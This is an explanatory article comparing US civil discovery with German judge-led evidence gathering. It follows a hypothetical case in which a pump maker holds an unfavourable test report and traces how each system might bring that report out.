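# Party-led discovery and judge-led evidence gathering: which brings out facts that hurt a party's case

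## What is discovery, and what do continental courts do instead?

Discovery is the pretrial stage of a United States civil lawsuit in which each side can compel the other to hand over documents and answer questions under oath. This includes material that hurts the side holding it. Most of continental Europe has no such stage. In Germany, the judge decides which evidence the court will hear and questions witnesses first, and a party rarely has to give its opponent a document that would damage its own case.

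Lawyers on both sides of the Atlantic have argued for decades about which arrangement is better, usually considering cost, speed, fairness and accuracy together. Which method brings out the facts that someone in the case would rather keep quiet is one part of that argument, and it deserves separate treatment.

### Some terms, and a broken pump

The United States belongs to the common law family, the legal systems that grew out of English law and rely heavily on judges' past decisions. Germany, France and most of their neighbours belong to the civil law family, which works mainly from written codes. Both families also use "civil" to describe cases about private rights, such as a dispute over a contract or an injury, as opposed to criminal prosecutions. Discovery in the sense above belongs to these cases.

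Suppose a factory buys an industrial pump, the pump fails, and the factory (the plaintiff) sues the maker (the defendant) for its losses. The maker's files contain an internal test report in which its engineers predicted exactly this failure. That prediction is an adverse fact, meaning a fact that weakens the case of the party that knows it or holds the proof of it. In version A of the story, the factory knows that the report exists, perhaps because a former employee of the maker mentioned it. In version B, the factory has never heard of the report.

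If the report stays in the drawer, the factory suffers because of the burden of proof. Wolf and Zeibig (2015) explain in *Evidence in Civil Law* that under German law each party must prove the facts on which it bases its claim or defence. A judge who has heard all the evidence and still cannot tell what happened must decide against the party with the burden. American plaintiffs face the same basic problem. So a defendant can often win without proving anything, by leaving the matter in doubt.

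German law also requires the plaintiff to allege the relevant facts in its written pleadings before anyone proves anything. If the plaintiff fails to do so even after a hint from the court, the court dismisses the claim. In version B, the factory can allege that the pump was defective, but it cannot allege anything specific about a test it does not know of.

### Discovery in outline

The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure govern civil cases in the federal trial courts. They took effect in September 1938 and, according to the U.S. Courts' *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* page, last changed in 2025. Individual American states had allowed one or another method of discovery before 1938, but the federal rules were the first to give lawyers all of them. *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the current text.

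Discovery starts with automatic disclosure, but Rule 26(a)(1) confines this to witnesses and documents that the disclosing party may use to support its own claims or defences. The pump maker does not intend to use the test report, so it need not mention the report. An adverse document normally comes to light because the opponent asks for it.

A party can ask for evidence in several ways. A document request under Rule 34 obliges the other side to produce papers, electronic files or physical objects in its possession, custody or control. Under Rule 33, a party may send another party up to 25 written questions, called interrogatories, and the recipient must answer each one fully and under oath within 30 days. In a deposition, a lawyer questions a witness in person under oath before trial while an officer records the answers. Each side may take ten depositions without the court's permission,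 each lasting at most one day of seven hours. If a lawyer objects to a question, the officer records the objection, but the witness must usually still answer.

Under Rule 30(b)(6), which covers testimony from companies, the factory can list topics, such as the testing of this pump model, and the maker must then send people who can testify to what the company knows or could reasonably find out. That makes it harder for the maker to put up a witness who knows nothing about those topics.

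Rule 26(b)(1) sets the outer limit for all of these methods. A party may obtain any matter that is relevant to any party's claim or defence and proportional to the needs of the case, unless it is privileged (the usual example is a confidential exchange with a lawyer). Because the rule covers "any party's" claim or defence, the factory can ask for material that undermines the maker's defence. The material does not have to be admissible at trial, so a party can obtain a hearsay memo that leads to a live witness.

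The proportionality requirement narrows discovery. The court weighs the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's access to the information and its resources, how much the material would help resolve the dispute, and whether the burden outweighs the benefit. The rulemakers added this test to the definition of scope in December 2015, after decades of complaints about the cost of discovery. In the pump case, the access factor favours the factory because only the maker has the test files.

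Lawyers run nearly all of discovery. They meet, draft a discovery plan, and send requests and answers directly to each other. The handbook chapter *Discovery Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* gives the purpose as better fact-finding and fewer surprises at trial, without the delay of involving a judge. The judge steps in when one side asks for an order compelling an answer or the other asks for protection from a request, but the rules also require the judge to limit duplicative requests without waiting for a complaint. Under Rule 37, an evasive answer counts as a failure to answer. If a party defies an order to produce evidence, the court may accept the other side's version of the facts as established or even enter judgment for that side. The rule has separate sanctions for destroying evidence.

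### What a document request reaches

In version A, the factory asks for the report by name. In version B, it can request the report without knowing that it exists, because Rule 34 requires a request to describe with reasonable particularity "each item or category of items". The factory need only guess that a pump maker tests its pumps. It can then ask for all reports of endurance tests on this pump model over the past ten years, a category that includes the report.

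The maker has 30 days to respond. If it objects, it must give specific reasons and state whether it is withholding anything because of the objection. Under the rules as written, the request therefore covers the report in both versions.

In practice, the report can still go missing, because the maker's own people search its files. The maker's lawyer signs the response, certifying after a reasonable inquiry that it complies with the rules. If the report is missing, the factory will notice in version A, but in version B probably nobody outside the maker will. The factory can reduce this risk by asking for a sworn list of every test or by deposing the engineer in charge of testing, but both depend on someone at the maker answering honestly.

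In Version B, a badly drafted request can also fail. A request for customer complaints would not cover the report, and the company could object that a request for every document about every pump it has ever made is disproportionate.

### Four places to lose a fact

Between the drawer and the judgment, an adverse fact can drop out at four steps:

1. Nobody searches for it.
2. The holder does not produce it.
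3. A lawyer leaves it out of what the court sees.
4. The judge has it and misreads it.

These steps are worth separating because people who argue for one system or the other often address a single step and then draw conclusions about the whole process. A wise and experienced judge can correct a misreading of the evidence but can do nothing with a report that the manufacturer never handed over.

| Step | United States federal civil case | Ordinary German civil case |
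|---|---|---|
| Search | The opponent's lawyers decide what to ask for; the holder looks through its own files | Each party looks through its own material |
| Production | The holder, under a general duty to answer proper requests | The holder, in limited instances only |
| Selection for the court | Each side's lawyers | The parties allege facts and name witnesses; the judge decides which evidence to take |
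| Reading | The judge, or a jury in the fairly rare civil jury trial | The judge, who must give reasons |

The American system can safely let lawyers choose which evidence to present because each side must hand over documents to the other. Once the factory has a copy of the report, it hardly matters if the maker's lawyer leaves it out, since the factory's lawyer has every reason to present it. The weak point is that each party searches its own files for the documents it must hand over.

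In a German civil court, the weak point comes earlier. As the chapter *Germany* in the same handbook explains, each party presents its case on the facts it knows. If the factory does not know of the report and the maker does not mention it, the judge's skill at selecting and reading evidence will not help bring it out.

### The German civil judge is not an investigator

In an ordinary German civil case, the parties, not the court, supply the facts. This is the party presentation principle (*Beibringungsgrundsatz*). Many sources call continental procedure "inquisitorial", which suggests that the judge goes looking for facts. That description roughly fits a German criminal court, but not an ordinary civil case. According to the European e-Justice Portal, the European Union's public guide to national law, only the parties may put forward the issues and the evidence. Although German law is codified,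 no section of the Code of Civil Procedure states the principle. Wolf and Zeibig explain that scholars derived it from the individual rules, and that those rules, rather than the principle, bind the courts.

If the maker asserts that the pump passed all its tests and the factory does not dispute it, the court must treat the assertion as true. A party's admission of a fact binds the court even when evidence the court has already heard contradicts the admission. According to Bernstein's *Whose Advantage After All?* (1988), a judge who disbelieves what the parties agree on has no power to bring in evidence on the point, apart from exceptions such as family matters.

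The strictest limits apply to witnesses. The court can call only people whom a party has named, and the party must also identify the facts that each witness is supposed to know. According to Bernstein, the court may not lead the witness beyond those facts, and the witness may not volunteer anything further. In version B, the maker's test engineer may therefore never testify. Even if the factory names the engineer for another reason, such as to describe the pump's delivery, the test could easily fall outside the permitted topic.

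The principle has limits. A civil court may order documents, an inspection or an expert opinion even if neither party has offered them, and in some circumstances it may order a party to testify. The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, has restricted the power over documents to cases where a party has already introduced concrete facts that the document could prove. Section 139 of the code, which *Legal Evidence in Germany* prints in English, also requires the court to discuss the facts with the parties, ask questions, and press for complete statements on everything significant.

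That duty could matter in version B. A judge with some experience of machinery might well ask the maker what testing it had done, and the maker is not allowed to lie in reply. But the judge would have to think of the question unprompted, since nothing in the file points to a report. Wolf and Zeibig conclude that the law dilutes the party presentation principle and leaves the extent mainly to the court's discretion. That seems a fair description, and also a reason not to rely on the duty.

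German law does require judges to investigate the facts in criminal cases, in the administrative, social and tax courts, and in some family proceedings. This is called the court investigation principle (*Untersuchungsgrundsatz*). The German reply to the 2019 questionnaire of the EU Forum of Judges for the Environment (EUFJE) states that an administrative court must research the relevant facts itself, independently of what the parties submit. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, explains that judges have this duty because the substantive truth counts in these courts, not a version the parties have agreed on.

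Suppose the pump is in a sewage works, and a neighbour challenges the works' permit before an administrative court. If the permit depends on whether the pump is reliable, the judges must investigate its reliability themselves, whether or not the neighbour has raised it. The labour courts apply both principles. When an employee contests a dismissal, the parties supply the facts, but in disputes under the law on works councils, the elected bodies that represent staff, the court investigates. Who gathers the facts therefore depends on the kind of dispute, even within a single country, and a label such as "the continental system" obscures this difference.

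### A quarrel over a word

Writers disagree about whether to call a German civil trial adversarial. The Law Library of Congress' *German Civil Procedure and Discovery* (1992) states that it is "not based on the adversary system" and that the court's function is to find the truth. In 1988 Bernstein, a Duke law professor with German and American degrees, argued that both countries' systems are adversarial and that the German civil judge as investigator is "a chimera". He was responding to a dispute between two American scholars, John Langbein, who preferred the German way of gathering facts, and Samuel Gross, who defended the American one. Bernstein could quote Langbein in support, since Langbein had also written that German lawyers argue as partisans from the first pleading to the last.

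The disagreement over whether German civil procedure is adversarial is largely about definitions, since nobody disputes how either source describes the procedure. Bernstein calls a system adversarial if the lawyers determine the scope and course of the case through their pleadings, admissions and appeals, and German civil procedure meets that definition. The Law Library of Congress looks at the hearing, where the judge questions the witnesses and the lawyers may only add questions of their own.

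Bernstein has the better case on the one point of substance, whether the civil court's task is to find the truth. A court that must accept a falsehood the parties agree on is not searching for the truth. Wolf and Zeibig, who themselves call German civil procedure adversarial, also describe a tension between the adversarial principle and the goal of material truth. But Bernstein goes a little too far when he treats the parties and their lawyers as checks on the judge and as equally important. The judge decides whether and when to hear a witness, and a German lawyer cannot get around a refusal by taking a deposition.

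The plainer terms "party-led" and "judge-led" avoid the quarrel. In party-led procedure, the parties' lawyers search for, select and present the evidence. In judge-led procedure, the judge decides what evidence the court takes and questions the witnesses first. Calling a procedure "judge-led" or "inquisitorial" doesn't specify who looks for the facts. German civil and administrative courts are both judge-led, but an ordinary civil court works with the facts the parties bring, while an administrative court has to find out the facts itself.

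## How does a German judge gather evidence, step by step?

Suppose the factory files its claim over the broken pump in a German regional court. It alleges that the shaft bearing was too weak for continuous running and seized. The maker replies that the bearing was sound and that the factory's staff let the pump run dry. The test report predicting the bearing failure is in the maker's files. As before, the factory knows about the report in version A but not in version B.

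In *Civil Justice Systems in Europe and the United States*, the German comparative lawyer Kötz (2003) describes a continental civil action as a series of separate meetings with the judge, which looks little like an American trial. Some meetings last only a few minutes, and the parties exchange written arguments in between until the case is ready for judgment.

In this format, the parties need to know less in advance, because a German judge can adjourn and let a surprised party answer at the next hearing. An American court cannot easily send a jury home and recall it a month later, so each side has to learn before the trial what the other will present. But von Mehren (1988) points out in *Some Comparative Reflections on First Instance Civil Procedure* that discovery acquired a second use in America, which is to force out material that a party would otherwise suppress because it helps the opponent.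 Adjourning a hearing does not bring out such material.

### Pleadings and offers of proof

According to Wolf and Zeibig, a German judge works through the written pleadings in a fixed order. The judge first asks whether the facts the plaintiff alleges, if true, would support the claim, and then which of them the defendant disputes. The judge then looks for an offer of proof (*Beweisantritt*) from the party with the burden of proof, but only for the disputed facts. If that party has offered no proof of a disputed fact, the court does not have to hear the other side's evidence on it.

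A party must tie each offer of evidence to a particular allegation, and this includes offers of witnesses under section 373 of the Code of Civil Procedure (*Zivilprozessordnung*, ZPO). The factory might write that the bearing could not withstand continuous running and add underneath, "Proof: expert opinion; testimony of the maintenance foreman", with the foreman's name. It should do this early, because the court can reject evidence that a party offers late through gross negligence if admitting it would cause considerable delay.

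In version A, the factory pleads that the maker tested this model and that the test predicted the failure. It names the test engineer as a witness. Section 138 obliges the maker to respond to the allegation before anyone testifies, and silence counts as an admission. A party may plead ignorance only of things it neither did nor perceived itself, and a company can hardly plead ignorance of a test its own engineers ran. So the maker has to admit the test or lie about it, and the judge knows from the first exchange of pleadings that there may be a report.

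In version B, the bearing broke, so the factory pleads that it was weak. The pleadings contain nothing about a test unless the maker mentions one, which it might do if the factory sues under German tort law. In that case, the factory must prove the defect and that the defect caused its loss. But according to the European Judicial Network's *Taking of evidence*, the official guide to the German rules, the maker must then prove that it met its own duties, including hazard prevention. It will be tempted to talk about testing to show this, and the factory's lawyer can then ask which tests. A maker that remembers the report will presumably avoid the subject if it can.

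### The judge's questions

Much of the questioning that section 139 requires happens before or at the first hearing. The court can ask for further details in writing, and under section 141 it can order a party to attend in person and explain the facts. If a party has plainly overlooked a point, the judge must point it out to them before basing a decision on it.

The judge also has to stay impartial, which limits how much help a party can expect. For example, Wolf and Zeibig write that the judge may not prompt a defendant to argue that a claim is too old, even when that argument would win the case. German lawyers disagree about whether the judge owes a party with a lawyer the same guidance as a party without one.

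The official English translation of the *German Code of Civil Procedure* includes amendments only up to October 2013, except in its book on arbitration. It therefore lacks a sentence later added to Section 139(1) that allows the court to structure the proceedings and deal with the issues in stages. This addition gives the judge more control over the order of business but no new way to gather facts.

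In version A, the judge can ask when the test took place, how long the pump ran and who signed the report. In version B, the most promising question is how the maker knows that the bearing was suitable for continuous running. This question seems well within section 139, since the maker has asserted that the bearing was sound and the judge is asking it to complete that assertion. An honest answer would probably lead the judge to the test.

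A general question about whether the maker holds any unfavourable papers would be much harder to justify. According to *Beweisaufnahme*, the German version of the European Judicial Network's guide, evidence that a court takes on its own initiative must rest on what the parties have coherently alleged, and the court may not use it to explore the facts.

### Choosing which disputes to hear

Once the court knows what the parties disagree about, it decides which disputed facts need evidence. It can announce its decision informally at the hearing or issue an evidence order (*Beweisbeschluss*). Under section 359, the court must state in the order which disputed facts it will take evidence on, which witnesses or experts it will hear, and which party relies on each of them.

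According to Kötz, the court hears no witness on a point that makes no legal difference or that the opponent has not specifically challenged. It can also take the issues in whatever order is likely to finish the case soonest. If the maker argues that the factory sued too late, the judge can take evidence on the delivery date first. If the claim turns out to be too old, the case ends before anyone examines the bearing, and the report doesn't affect the outcome, even in version A.

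A judge has less freedom to refuse evidence on a point that does matter. The European Judicial Network lists the usual grounds for refusal, which include evidence that is unobtainable, evidence offered too late, and evidence for an allegation that is only a guess. A court can rarely refuse evidence as unsuitable, because it may not assess evidence before taking it. In version A, the judge therefore can't refuse to hear the test engineer merely because an employee of the maker will probably defend the pump.

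In version B, the order covers the strength of the bearing and whether the pump ran dry. It does not list the test separately, because nobody has alleged it. The court can revise the order later, so the judge can add the test if it comes up at the second hearing. The view of the law on which the court based the order does not bind it when it gives judgment.

Von Mehren thought German courts could probably do much more to prompt the production of evidence than they typically did in 1988, because only witness testimony requires a party's request.

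### Witnesses

The judge examines each witness individually, out of earshot of those who will testify later, and begins by warning the witness to tell the truth. The court may put the witness under oath, but only after the testimony. In the oath, as reproduced in Jurafuchs' *§ 392 ZPO Nacheid; Eidesnorm* as of May 2026, the witness swears to have told the truth and concealed nothing.

Under section 396, the witness first gives a connected account of what they know about the subject of the examination. The judge then asks questions to clarify and complete the account and to find out how the witness knows these things. Last, under section 397, the parties may have the judge ask any question they think useful, and their lawyers may question the witness directly. The court rules on any objection to a question.

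Lawyers use this right sparingly. According to Kötz, this is because the judge has usually covered the relevant points already, and because a lawyer who questions a witness at length after the judge has finished may seem to imply that the court does not know how to do its job. That reluctance could matter in version B, where the judge may not have thought to ask about testing.

In version A, the evidence order names the test as a subject, and the judge asks the engineer about it. Under section 378, witnesses must check their knowledge against documents and refresh their memory, but they don't have to look into matters they know nothing about. The engineer should therefore reread the report before coming to court.

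The engineer may still decline particular questions under Section 384, which covers answers that would cause the witness or a close relative direct financial loss, bring dishonour or a risk of prosecution, or reveal a trade secret. The details of the bearing design might well be a trade secret, but the fact that the pump failed a test seems less likely to be one. A witness who refuses to testify without a valid reason faces a fine of up to €1,000 and, if the fine goes unpaid, up to six weeks in custody.

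Version B depends heavily on how the factory phrases its offer of proof. Suppose the factory finds the engineer's name on a data sheet and offers the engineer as a witness to testify that the bearing was too weak for continuous running. The judge will then ask for everything the engineer knows on that subject, and a truthful account would have to include the test. If the factory offered the engineer only to testify about which type of bearing the maker installed, the test would fall outside the permitted topic. The broader offer looks like the best route to the report in version B. The maker could object that the factory is guessing, but the seized bearing gives the guess some basis.

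The factory's lawyer would be more likely to phrase the offer well after talking to people who had worked for the maker. German lawyers are traditionally wary of such conversations. Kötz summarises the bar's 1973 guidelines as advising contact with witnesses outside court only in special circumstances. The text he prints is somewhat milder. It allowed a lawyer to question a potential witness if this was necessary to clarify the facts, and to have the witness sign a record, but the lawyer had to avoid any appearance of undue influence.

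The bar dropped the rule in 1996, but Kötz reports that the reluctance remained because judges tend to distrust a witness who has spent hours with a lawyer. A lawyer also cannot question an unwilling witness before the hearing. The International Association of Defense Counsel, whose survey covers Germany, reports no oral examinations or exchange of witness statements at that stage. So the conversation that turns version B into version A, in which a former employee mentions the report, has to be voluntary, and custom makes it a little less likely.

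A fact can also be left out of the record after a witness has stated it. Kötz describes the judge pausing from time to time to dictate a summary of the testimony. There is usually no full transcript. At the end, the clerk reads the summary back, and the witness or the lawyers can suggest corrections. A lawyer can insist on the exact words where they are critical. If the engineer mentions an endurance run in passing and the judge leaves it out of the summary, the factory's lawyer has to notice the omission and ask the judge to add it.

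### The court's expert

The judge will probably need an engineer's help to decide why the bearing seized. Under section 404, the court decides how many experts to appoint and chooses them. It can ask the parties for names, and if they agree on someone, it must accept their choice. If the field has publicly appointed experts, the court must choose one of them unless special circumstances call for someone else.

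The English translation is out of date here too. A later amendment added that the court may hear the parties on the choice of expert before appointing one, and the paragraphs that follow have moved down by one. According to the government's bill in the Bundestag, the German parliament, checking an expert's neutrality and competence early would avoid disputes and repeat appointments.

Section 404a puts the judge in charge of the expert's work. The judge frames the question, decides whether the expert may contact the parties, and must tell the parties what instructions the expert has received. If the parties dispute the underlying facts, the judge decides which facts the expert should assume. The expert normally assesses facts that the court supplies, but the European Judicial Network notes an exception for facts that only a specialist can establish, such as a doctor's diagnosis. Finding out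 why a bearing seized seems to be a similar task.

For the factory in version B, the expert may matter more than any witness. An engineer who takes the pump apart could find that the bearing was too small without seeing the maker's report. The factory would then have proof of the defect, but not proof that the maker knew about it in advance. If the maker has the pump and obstructs an inspection it could reasonably be expected to allow, section 371 lets the court treat the factory's description of the pump as proven.

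The expert has less to examine if the factory has already scrapped the pump or the damage has destroyed the traces, and must then rely on documents. An experienced engineer will know that pump makers run endurance tests and could tell the judge that the results would help, so the court has a second person who might think to ask for them. The expert still has no right to search the maker's files, so any request has to go through the judge and meet the rules on producing documents. In version A, the judge can ask the expert from the start what the alleged test result would mean for the bearing.

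Under section 411, the parties have a reasonable period to send the court their objections to the expert's report and any further questions, and the court can call the expert to explain the report in person. The DRB, the German association of judges and prosecutors, cites Federal Constitutional Court decisions for the view that the right to be heard generally includes having the court's expert heard. According to the *Merkblatt für die Sachverständigenanhörung*, a leaflet on expert hearings, a party's privately hired expert, such as an engineer, may question the court's expert on the party's behalf, though the judge should stop irrelevant and exploratory questions.

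According to the European Judicial Network, a private report counts as expert evidence only in exceptional cases and with both sides' consent. But a party may file one with its pleadings, and the International Association of Defense Counsel notes that the court's expert must then consider it. So the factory in version B can use a private report to put technical doubts into the file, including doubts about whether the maker could have released this pump without noticing the problem.

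If the expert has ties to the maker, the factory must act quickly. OLG Bamberg (2024), a Bavarian appeal court, held that a party who challenges an expert for having worked with the other side must generally do so within two weeks of learning of the appointment. It also held that a lack of expertise does not normally suggest bias. The remedy for an incompetent report is section 412, which lets the court order a new one, from the same expert or a different one, if it finds the first unsatisfactory.

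### Questioning the parties themselves

An American lawyer would probably want to depose the maker's managing director early. In Germany, the director cannot be a witness, because anyone who legally represents a party counts as the party. The court can formally question a party, but by law only as a last resort.

Under section 445, a party that has not fully proved its point by other means can ask the court to examine its opponent. The court refuses if it considers the opposite already proven. Under section 448, the judge can also examine one or both parties without a request when the evidence so far has not settled the matter. The judge can do this regardless of who bears the burden of proof, but the European Judicial Network adds that there must already be some likelihood that the alleged fact is true. A party is examined much like a witness, first giving an account, then answering questions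 from the judge and then from the other side.

In version A, the factory can ask the court to examine the director about the report itself. In version B, it can ask for an examination on whether the bearing was too weak, and its lawyer can follow up with a question about testing. Unlike naming a witness, this doesn't require the factory to know who ran the tests. But the director may know little about a test done years ago. And if the court thinks the evidence already favours the maker, it may have no reason to question anyone further under section 448.

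### Judgment and appeal

After taking the evidence, the court discusses the results with the parties and then evaluates everything under section 286. German law has few fixed rules for weighing evidence, so the judge can believe either the engineer or the expert. The judge can also consider how the parties behaved in the proceedings. If someone asks the director about testing and gets an evasive answer, the judge can count that against the maker.

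A German judge needs more than a high probability to find a fact proven, according to the European Judicial Network. The judge must be certain enough to silence remaining doubts, though not to exclude them entirely. American civil courts usually require only that a fact be more likely than not.

This means a missing report hurts the factory more. In version B, a judge might finish the case thinking that the bearing was probably to blame but still taking the dry-running theory seriously, and the factory would then lose. In version A, the report or the engineer's testimony about it could easily remove that doubt. Kötz accepts that a civil court must sometimes decide a case knowing that it doesn't have the whole truth, because evidence was incomplete or somebody withheld it. In version B, the judge might not know that anything was missing.

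Suppose the factory loses the case, and a week later a former employee tells it about the test. The factory can appeal, but under section 529 the appeal court works from the facts that the first court found, unless there are specific reasons to doubt them. The appeal court must hear a witness again before judging that person's credibility differently.

Section 531 sets a separate test for new facts. The appeal court admits them if the party was not negligent in leaving them out. The factory in version B should be able to meet this test, since it could not plead a report it had never heard of.

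The factory in version A would find it harder to present the report on appeal if it knew about the report and failed to plead it. It would have to show that the first court overlooked the issue or made a procedural error that kept the fact out. A judge's failure to give a hint required by section 139 could be such an error. For example, if the factory had mentioned "internal tests" in one vague sentence and the judge had never asked what that meant, the appeal court might let it present the report.

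## When must a German party hand over a document that hurts it?

So far the factory has had to get at the test report through people, such as the test engineer or the court's expert. Requiring the maker to hand over the report would be more direct, but German law allows this only in limited circumstances. Scherpf and Gontard (2023), two practising lawyers, explain in *Document Production in German-Seated Arbitrations Against the Background of the Civil Law* that parties in German courts generally disclose only the documents they intend to rely on.

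German law can compel a party to produce a document in two ways. A party can apply for a document that it has a right to or that its opponent has relied on, or the court can order production at its own discretion. Where neither is available, the rules on pleading sometimes force a party to state what it knows, and that can decide a case even without the document.

### Applying for a document

Sections 421 to 427 of the Code of Civil Procedure deal with a party that wants to prove something with a document its opponent holds. Under section 424, the application should cover five points:

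1. which document the party wants,
2. which facts the document will prove,
3. what the document contains, as fully as possible,
4. why the party believes that the opponent has it, and
5. why the opponent must produce it.

A party can complete this list only if it already knows a good deal about the document. In version B, the factory could not complete the first item.

In version A, the last point is the difficulty, because the code recognises only two grounds for requiring production. Under section 423, an opponent must produce a document it has cited as evidence in the case. Varga, in *Urkundenvorlage aus rechtsvergleichender Sicht*, a comparison of German and American rules on documents, considers a party unlikely to cite a relevant document that harms it. Here, the pump maker would have to cite the report in its own defence.

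The other ground, under section 422, is a right to the document under substantive law, such as contract or company law, rather than procedural law. Most of the rights Varga lists belong to people who already have a close legal relationship with the document's holder. For example, a client can demand an account from an agent, and a commercial agent can demand an extract from the principal's books.

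Section 810 of the Civil Code is more general. It gives anyone with a legal interest in seeing a document the right to inspect it if the document was drawn up in that person's interest, records a legal relationship between that person and someone else, or contains negotiations between them about a transaction.

The test report does not fit any of these well. The maker's engineers wrote it for the maker, and it has nothing to do with the sale to this factory. The factory would be much better off if it had bargained for test documents in the purchase contract. A clause covering "all endurance test reports for this model" would give the factory a right to the report even in version B, since a contract can cover documents the buyer has never heard of.

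If the maker says it does not have the report, section 426 allows the court to examine it about where the report is and order it to search carefully. If the maker disobeys a production order or searches carelessly, the court may, under section 427, accept a copy supplied by the applicant as accurate. If there is no copy, the court may treat the applicant's allegations about the document and its contents as proven.

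This penalty depends on how specifically the applicant can allege what the document says. If the former employee remembers that the report predicted a seized bearing, the factory can allege exactly that and may win on it. But the court has very little to treat as proven against a maker that refuses to hand over the report if the employee remembers only that there was "some test".

### An order at the court's discretion

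The second route doesn't require a right to the document. Under section 142, the court can order a party or an outsider to produce documents in its possession to which either party has referred, regardless of who has the burden of proof. In version A, the factory can therefore refer to the report in its pleadings and suggest that the court order the maker to produce it.

Writers date this rule to either 2001 or 2002. Parliament passed the reform on 17 May 2001, and it took effect on 1 January 2002, according to *Die ZPO-Reform im Praxistest* (2007), Forschungsstelle Anwaltsrecht's account of a lecture at the University of Münster. Before then, according to Varga, a party had to produce a document only if it had referred to it itself.

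Some German authors argued after the reform that the old restrictions still applied, so a court could order a party to produce only what its opponent had a right to see. Varga thought this made no sense, because outsiders would then have had wider duties than the parties. The Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) rejected the restrictive reading in a judgment of 26 June 2007. An order under section 142 does not depend on sections 422 and 423, but the party that wants the document must have set out a coherent case. The court may also consider how useful the document would be, whether the order is proportionate and whether it would expose secrets.

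An order against an outsider could help the factory if, say, an independent laboratory ran the endurance test. Varga explains that outsiders can refuse if producing the document would be unreasonable or if they could refuse to testify on the subject, for instance to protect a trade secret. The law lists no such grounds for the parties, and the court has to balance their interest in secrecy against the opponent's interest in effective legal protection.

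The sanctions also differ. An outsider who refuses without good reason faces fines and detention, as a witness would, while a party risks only disadvantages within the lawsuit. Scherpf and Gontard apply section 427 here as well, while Varga mentions an unfavourable assessment of the evidence and the rules on obstructing proof. The maker can therefore withhold the report if it is prepared to lose the case over it, but a laboratory cannot refuse so easily.

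### An implant maker asks for a file it has not seen

The Bundesgerichtshof's *Brustimplantat* (2022) shows how both routes apply to a single document. A Brazilian breast implant manufacturer began supplying a German distributor in 1992. In 2011, three years after they stopped working together, the distributor applied for a European patent on a way of making implants. The manufacturer sued for the patent, claiming that its own employees had invented the process.

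The distributor replied that it had developed the process itself, and relied on a technical file from 2007. But according to this file, it supplemented an earlier one from 2003, and the principles of the manufacturing process had not changed. The distributor also said it had started developing its own implant only in 2007. If the 2003 file already described the process, the distributor had probably learned it from the manufacturer. The manufacturer asked for the 2003 file, but the appeal court in Frankfurt refused the request.

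The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back. It agreed that section 423 did not apply, since the distributor had mentioned the 2003 file at most to explain its pleadings, not to prove anything. But it disagreed with the Frankfurt appeal court on section 810 of the Civil Code. That court had assumed that the distributor drew up the file purely in its own interest, to obtain the safety marking that implants need in Europe. The manufacturer also needed that marking because the implants were its products, so the file might have served the manufacturer's interest too.

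If that right failed, the appeal court would have to reconsider an order under section 142. The court had considered the distributor's interest in secrecy but not the manufacturer's interest in the file. It should have asked whether the distributor could black out the passages unrelated to the manufacturing process. By then, a new provision of patent law also allowed a secrecy order.

Gärtner and Plagge (2022), in *Litigating in a jurisdiction that does not recognize the concept of disclosure*, read the ruling as requiring judges to weigh both parties' interests fairly. This is encouraging for the factory in version A, because a maker that objects to revealing its bearing design can black out the drawings and leave the test result legible. But the factory's claim under section 810 is still weak. The factory could argue that the maker needed the test to certify the pump and that buyers benefit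 from certification, though its interest is more remote than that of the implant manufacturer, whose own sales depended on the file.

The case also suggests that the factory in version B should check the pump maker's filings for references to an endurance test. The implant manufacturer could refer to the 2003 file because the distributor's own exhibit mentioned it. A pump maker that files a data sheet or a certificate in its defence may have left in a similar reference. Varga notes that the court can also base an order on documents it notices in the papers before it, such as old correspondence attached to the pleadings. Either route would bring the factory close to version A, but both depend on the maker's carelessness.

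### How often do courts use section 142?

Hanns Prütting, the civil procedure scholar who gave the Münster lecture, had worked on an evaluation of the reform for the Federal Ministry of Justice. He called section 142 a change of system because it placed a purely procedural duty to produce documents on the party without the burden of proof. But he said it had received little attention in practice. The lawyers surveyed for the evaluation saw no particular change in their work from the reform as a whole, and only 5% saw its effects as entirely positive.

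Prütting's remark is an informed impression from only five years after the rule took effect, and the account of the lecture includes no count of production orders. Scherpf and Gontard gave a similar impression in 2023, writing that courts use the power with restraint and generally only for very specific, identifiable documents. Section 142 allows a German court to order production, but it is unwise to assume that the court will do so.

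### The ban on exploratory requests

German law forbids exploratory requests (*Ausforschung*), which a party makes to find out facts it cannot yet allege. The 2001 reform did not lift the ban. According to Varga, a party that relies on section 142 must identify the document specifically and support its request with detailed allegations. The Bundestag's legal affairs committee included a comparison with the American federal rules in its report to make clear that it did not intend to import discovery.

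One reason for the ban is the idea that a party does not have to help its opponent win. Varga traces this idea to Bundesgerichtshof case law, citing a 1990 decision. Another reason follows from the party presentation principle, which leaves it to the parties to present the facts. In a 2000 decision quoted by Varga, the Bundesgerichtshof held that an order under section 142 must not extend to exploring a different set of facts. Scherpf and Gontard summarise the court's position as allowing judges to use this power to obtain evidence but not to discover new facts.

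The ban doesn't require the party requesting a document to know what it says. The implant manufacturer knew that the 2003 file existed and couldn't quote it, but had good reasons to think it described the process. The Bundesgerichtshof told the appeal court to consider whether there was "a certain probability" that it did when assessing the manufacturer's interest in inspecting the file.

In version B, a lawyer might try to close this gap by alleging a suspicion. German courts let a party allege facts that it only suspects, provided it has some basis for the suspicion. The factory could allege that pump makers normally run endurance tests, that this maker must have run one on this model, and that the results must have revealed the weak bearing. It could then refer to "the endurance test report" and suggest that the court order the maker to produce it.

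The first two allegations are reasonable, but the third rests on a single bearing that seized, and the maker blames dry running for that. A sympathetic judge might still order production if the court's expert said any competent test would have revealed the problem. Most judges would probably call the request exploratory, particularly if the factory asked for all test reports from the past ten years. Such a request would be routine in an American court.

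### The duty to tell the truth

A party that does not have to produce a document may still have to address its contents. Section 138 requires the parties to state the facts truthfully and completely and to respond to the other side's allegations. On Scherpf and Gontard's narrow reading, this duty forbids a party to state what it knows to be untrue or to distort the facts deliberately, but does not oblige it to disclose damaging documents.

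In version B, the maker therefore may not deny that the bearing was too weak if it knows that the denial is false. A maker that believes its engineers' prediction may not deny it. But if the maker honestly thinks that the engineers were too pessimistic or that this pump ran dry, it can dispute the defect without mentioning the report. It still may not claim that all endurance tests were satisfactory, because if it discusses the tests, leaving out the bad one would be a distortion.

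The maker has fewer options in Version A because it has to respond to the factory's allegation about the test. If a different department ran the test, the maker must ask the people who worked on the test under its direction and tell the court what it learned.

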